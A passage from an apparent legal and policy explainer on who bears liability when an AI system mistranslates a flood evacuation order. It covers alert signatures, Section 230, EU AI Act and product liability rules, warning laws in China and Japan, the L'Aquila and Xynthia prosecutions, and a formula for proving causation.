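| Before signing, in the county's translation software | Passes |
| Between signing and the station | Fails |
| On the resident's phone, after delivery | Passes, because the check covers only the original text |

In the flood example, the signature would help the family's lawyers by proving that the county sent the fatal message, but it would not have protected the resident.

Signatures are still worth having, because they would stop a stranger from posing as the county. They also seem reliable, since only 23 of 20,682 participants in the 2023 national test reported a problem with the signature. The older system, in which stations pick up alerts from one another as audio, is harder to protect. An advisory council calculated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to such an alert, and the delay could grow with each station in the chain.

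Some of the other proposals would affect a wrong translation indirectly. The FCC asks whether carriers should repeat each phone alert at least once a minute while it is active. If they did, people who drove into the danger area would also get the wrong translation until the county cancelled it. The FCC also proposes giving every alert a universal number to block duplicates. The number could make it easier to find out afterwards which version a phone had received. The FCC's multilingual templates would prevent this error where they apply, but they don't include a general evacuation order.

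### A search company that repeated the error

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects an online service from liability for information that someone else provided. If a search engine merely displayed the county's Vietnamese text, its operator would have a strong defence.

An AI summary is a harder case because the law doesn't protect a company for content that it helped to create or develop, and a summary is new text written by the company's own model. The company could argue that it accurately summarised what the county had published. That defence works for the flood example, but not if the county's text was right and the model changed "leave" to "stay", or if the model invented a cancellation, as Grok did during the 2025 tsunami.

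The family would also have to prove that the resident saw the summary and relied on it. The summary may have made no difference if the alert on the phone had already told the resident to stay, but it could have been decisive if the resident had doubted the alert and searched to check it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. Its list of these systems includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or decides their priority, and AI that triages emergency patients. The list does not include AI that detects hazards for the public or drafts or translates public warnings, so those systems are high-risk only if they fall under another entry, such as safety components of critical infrastructure.

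This gap is hard to justify by the harm each error could do. A wrong priority delays help for one caller, while a wrong translation can mislead everyone who reads that language. The gap has little effect for now, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for systems on the list to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval start on 2 August 2028.

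A labelling rule is more relevant to warnings. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that they used AI. An evacuation notice is plainly of public interest, but the rule exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

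An authority that reviews its drafts therefore doesn't have to label them. That is reasonable when the reviewer can judge the text. But the article itself sets no standard for the review, so an authority might claim the exemption for a Vietnamese text that a Hungarian official had only glanced at. Readers would get a warning that was neither competently checked nor labelled. The exemption also doesn't determine who pays compensation if the text is wrong, which depends on other laws.

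#### Software as a product

The most important of those laws for the supplier is the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into their national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether installed or used over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

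The family would have to prove that the software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the death. They would not have to show that the supplier was careless. A court could order the supplier to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume a defect or causal link that the family had shown to be likely. The supplier could not use a contract or disclaimer to exclude its liability to the family.

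Its best argument would be that the family was really complaining about information, which the directive's introduction says is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question under an older version of the law. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

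But the family would be suing over the translation software, not the sentence it produced. If software made to translate evacuation orders reverses the meaning of one, it has failed at the job the authority bought it to do. This seems the better reading of a directive written to cover AI, though no court has confirmed it yet. A supplier might still avoid liability if it had sold a general translation tool and clearly warned against using it for emergencies.

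The directive mainly covers manufacturers and sellers, so a public authority that only uses the software would usually answer under its own country's law on public liability.

### Who may issue a warning in China and Japan

Some countries try to prevent wrong warnings by limiting who may issue them. In China, only official bodies may do so. Wang, who reports on the Chinese platform that texted residents AI-written rainstorm messages, cites Article 22 of the country's Meteorology Law as the basis for this rule. Under Article 38, the authorities can order violators to correct the breach, warn them and fine them up to 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000.

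The weather administration also told companies that use AI for weather content to check it against official data and to state which station issued the forecast and when. This rule is useful for search summaries because a reader who sees that a warning is six hours old has a reason to look for a newer one.

Article 23 of Japan's Meteorological Service Act lets only the Japan Meteorological Agency issue weather, earthquake, tsunami and flood warnings, with limited exceptions. Private companies need a licence to publish their own forecasts. Mayors order evacuations under a separate disaster law.

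These laws make it easy to act against an unofficial alarm, but they also forbid some warnings that might have been correct and early. They are a poor fit for the flood example because an authorised body issued the wrong text.

Existing rules also deal poorly with false reassurance. In March 2026 Japan's parliament discussed who is responsible for false AI summaries, such as the one Google reportedly showed during the tsunami warning of December 2025. Japan's ban on issuing warnings doesn't clearly settle this, because a summary saying that there is no warning is not itself a warning. Someone harmed by such a summary would have to rely on Japan's general negligence law and prove that the company should have prevented the error and that the summary caused the harm.

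If the public body made the mistake, the victim can claim compensation from the state or municipality under Japan's State Redress Act when an official was negligent in exercising public power. The official normally doesn't have to pay the victim.

### What the L'Aquila courts asked

The closest precedent for a fatal message to stay put comes from L'Aquila, in central Italy, and did not involve software. In early 2009, weeks of small earthquakes worried people there. On 31 March experts met in L'Aquila to assess the risk. Before the meeting Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said in a television interview that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy. That was scientifically wrong. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

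In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Headlines around the world said that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Pielke (2012) thought the case raised more important questions about scientists' roles in policy and politics, and saw very little reason for American scientists to fear liability for wrong forecasts.

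The appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015. The courts had to decide who had given the reassurance, whether there was a sound basis for it, and whether particular victims had stayed indoors because of it. Relatives testified that their families used to leave the house after a tremor but had stopped after hearing officials on television.

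France has also prosecuted officials over a natural disaster. After storm Xynthia flooded a coastal town in 2010, a court sentenced the town's mayor, René Marratier, to four years in prison. An appeal court later reduced this to a suspended sentence. According to Columbia Law School's account of the trial, many jurisdictions recognise criminal liability for grossly negligent conduct that causes death.

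The first of the L'Aquila questions is hard to apply to an AI translation, because no person said "stay". A prosecutor would have to look for someone who knew, or should have known, that the system could reverse an order and who let it publish translations without a check. That might be a manager who had read a report of the same error a month earlier, but probably not the duty officer who approved the English text.

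The question about particular victims applies in civil cases too. Let L be the share of people who would leave after reading the correct order, and S the share who would leave even after reading "stay". If everyone in the second group would also have obeyed the correct order, then among those who read "stay" and stayed,

share who would have left after a correct order = (L − S) / (1 − S)

With L at 60% and S at 10%, this is 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so the family would just succeed on this point. With L at 50%, the figure falls to 44% and they would fail, even though the translation was equally wrong. (The sum also assumes that leaving would have saved the resident's life.)

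Courts prefer evidence about the individual to averages like these. A packed bag by the door, or a message to a daughter saying "they tell us to stay", could settle whether the resident would have left if the warning had been correct. Proof that the resident left promptly during an earlier flood, after a correct order in Vietnamese, could also settle it.
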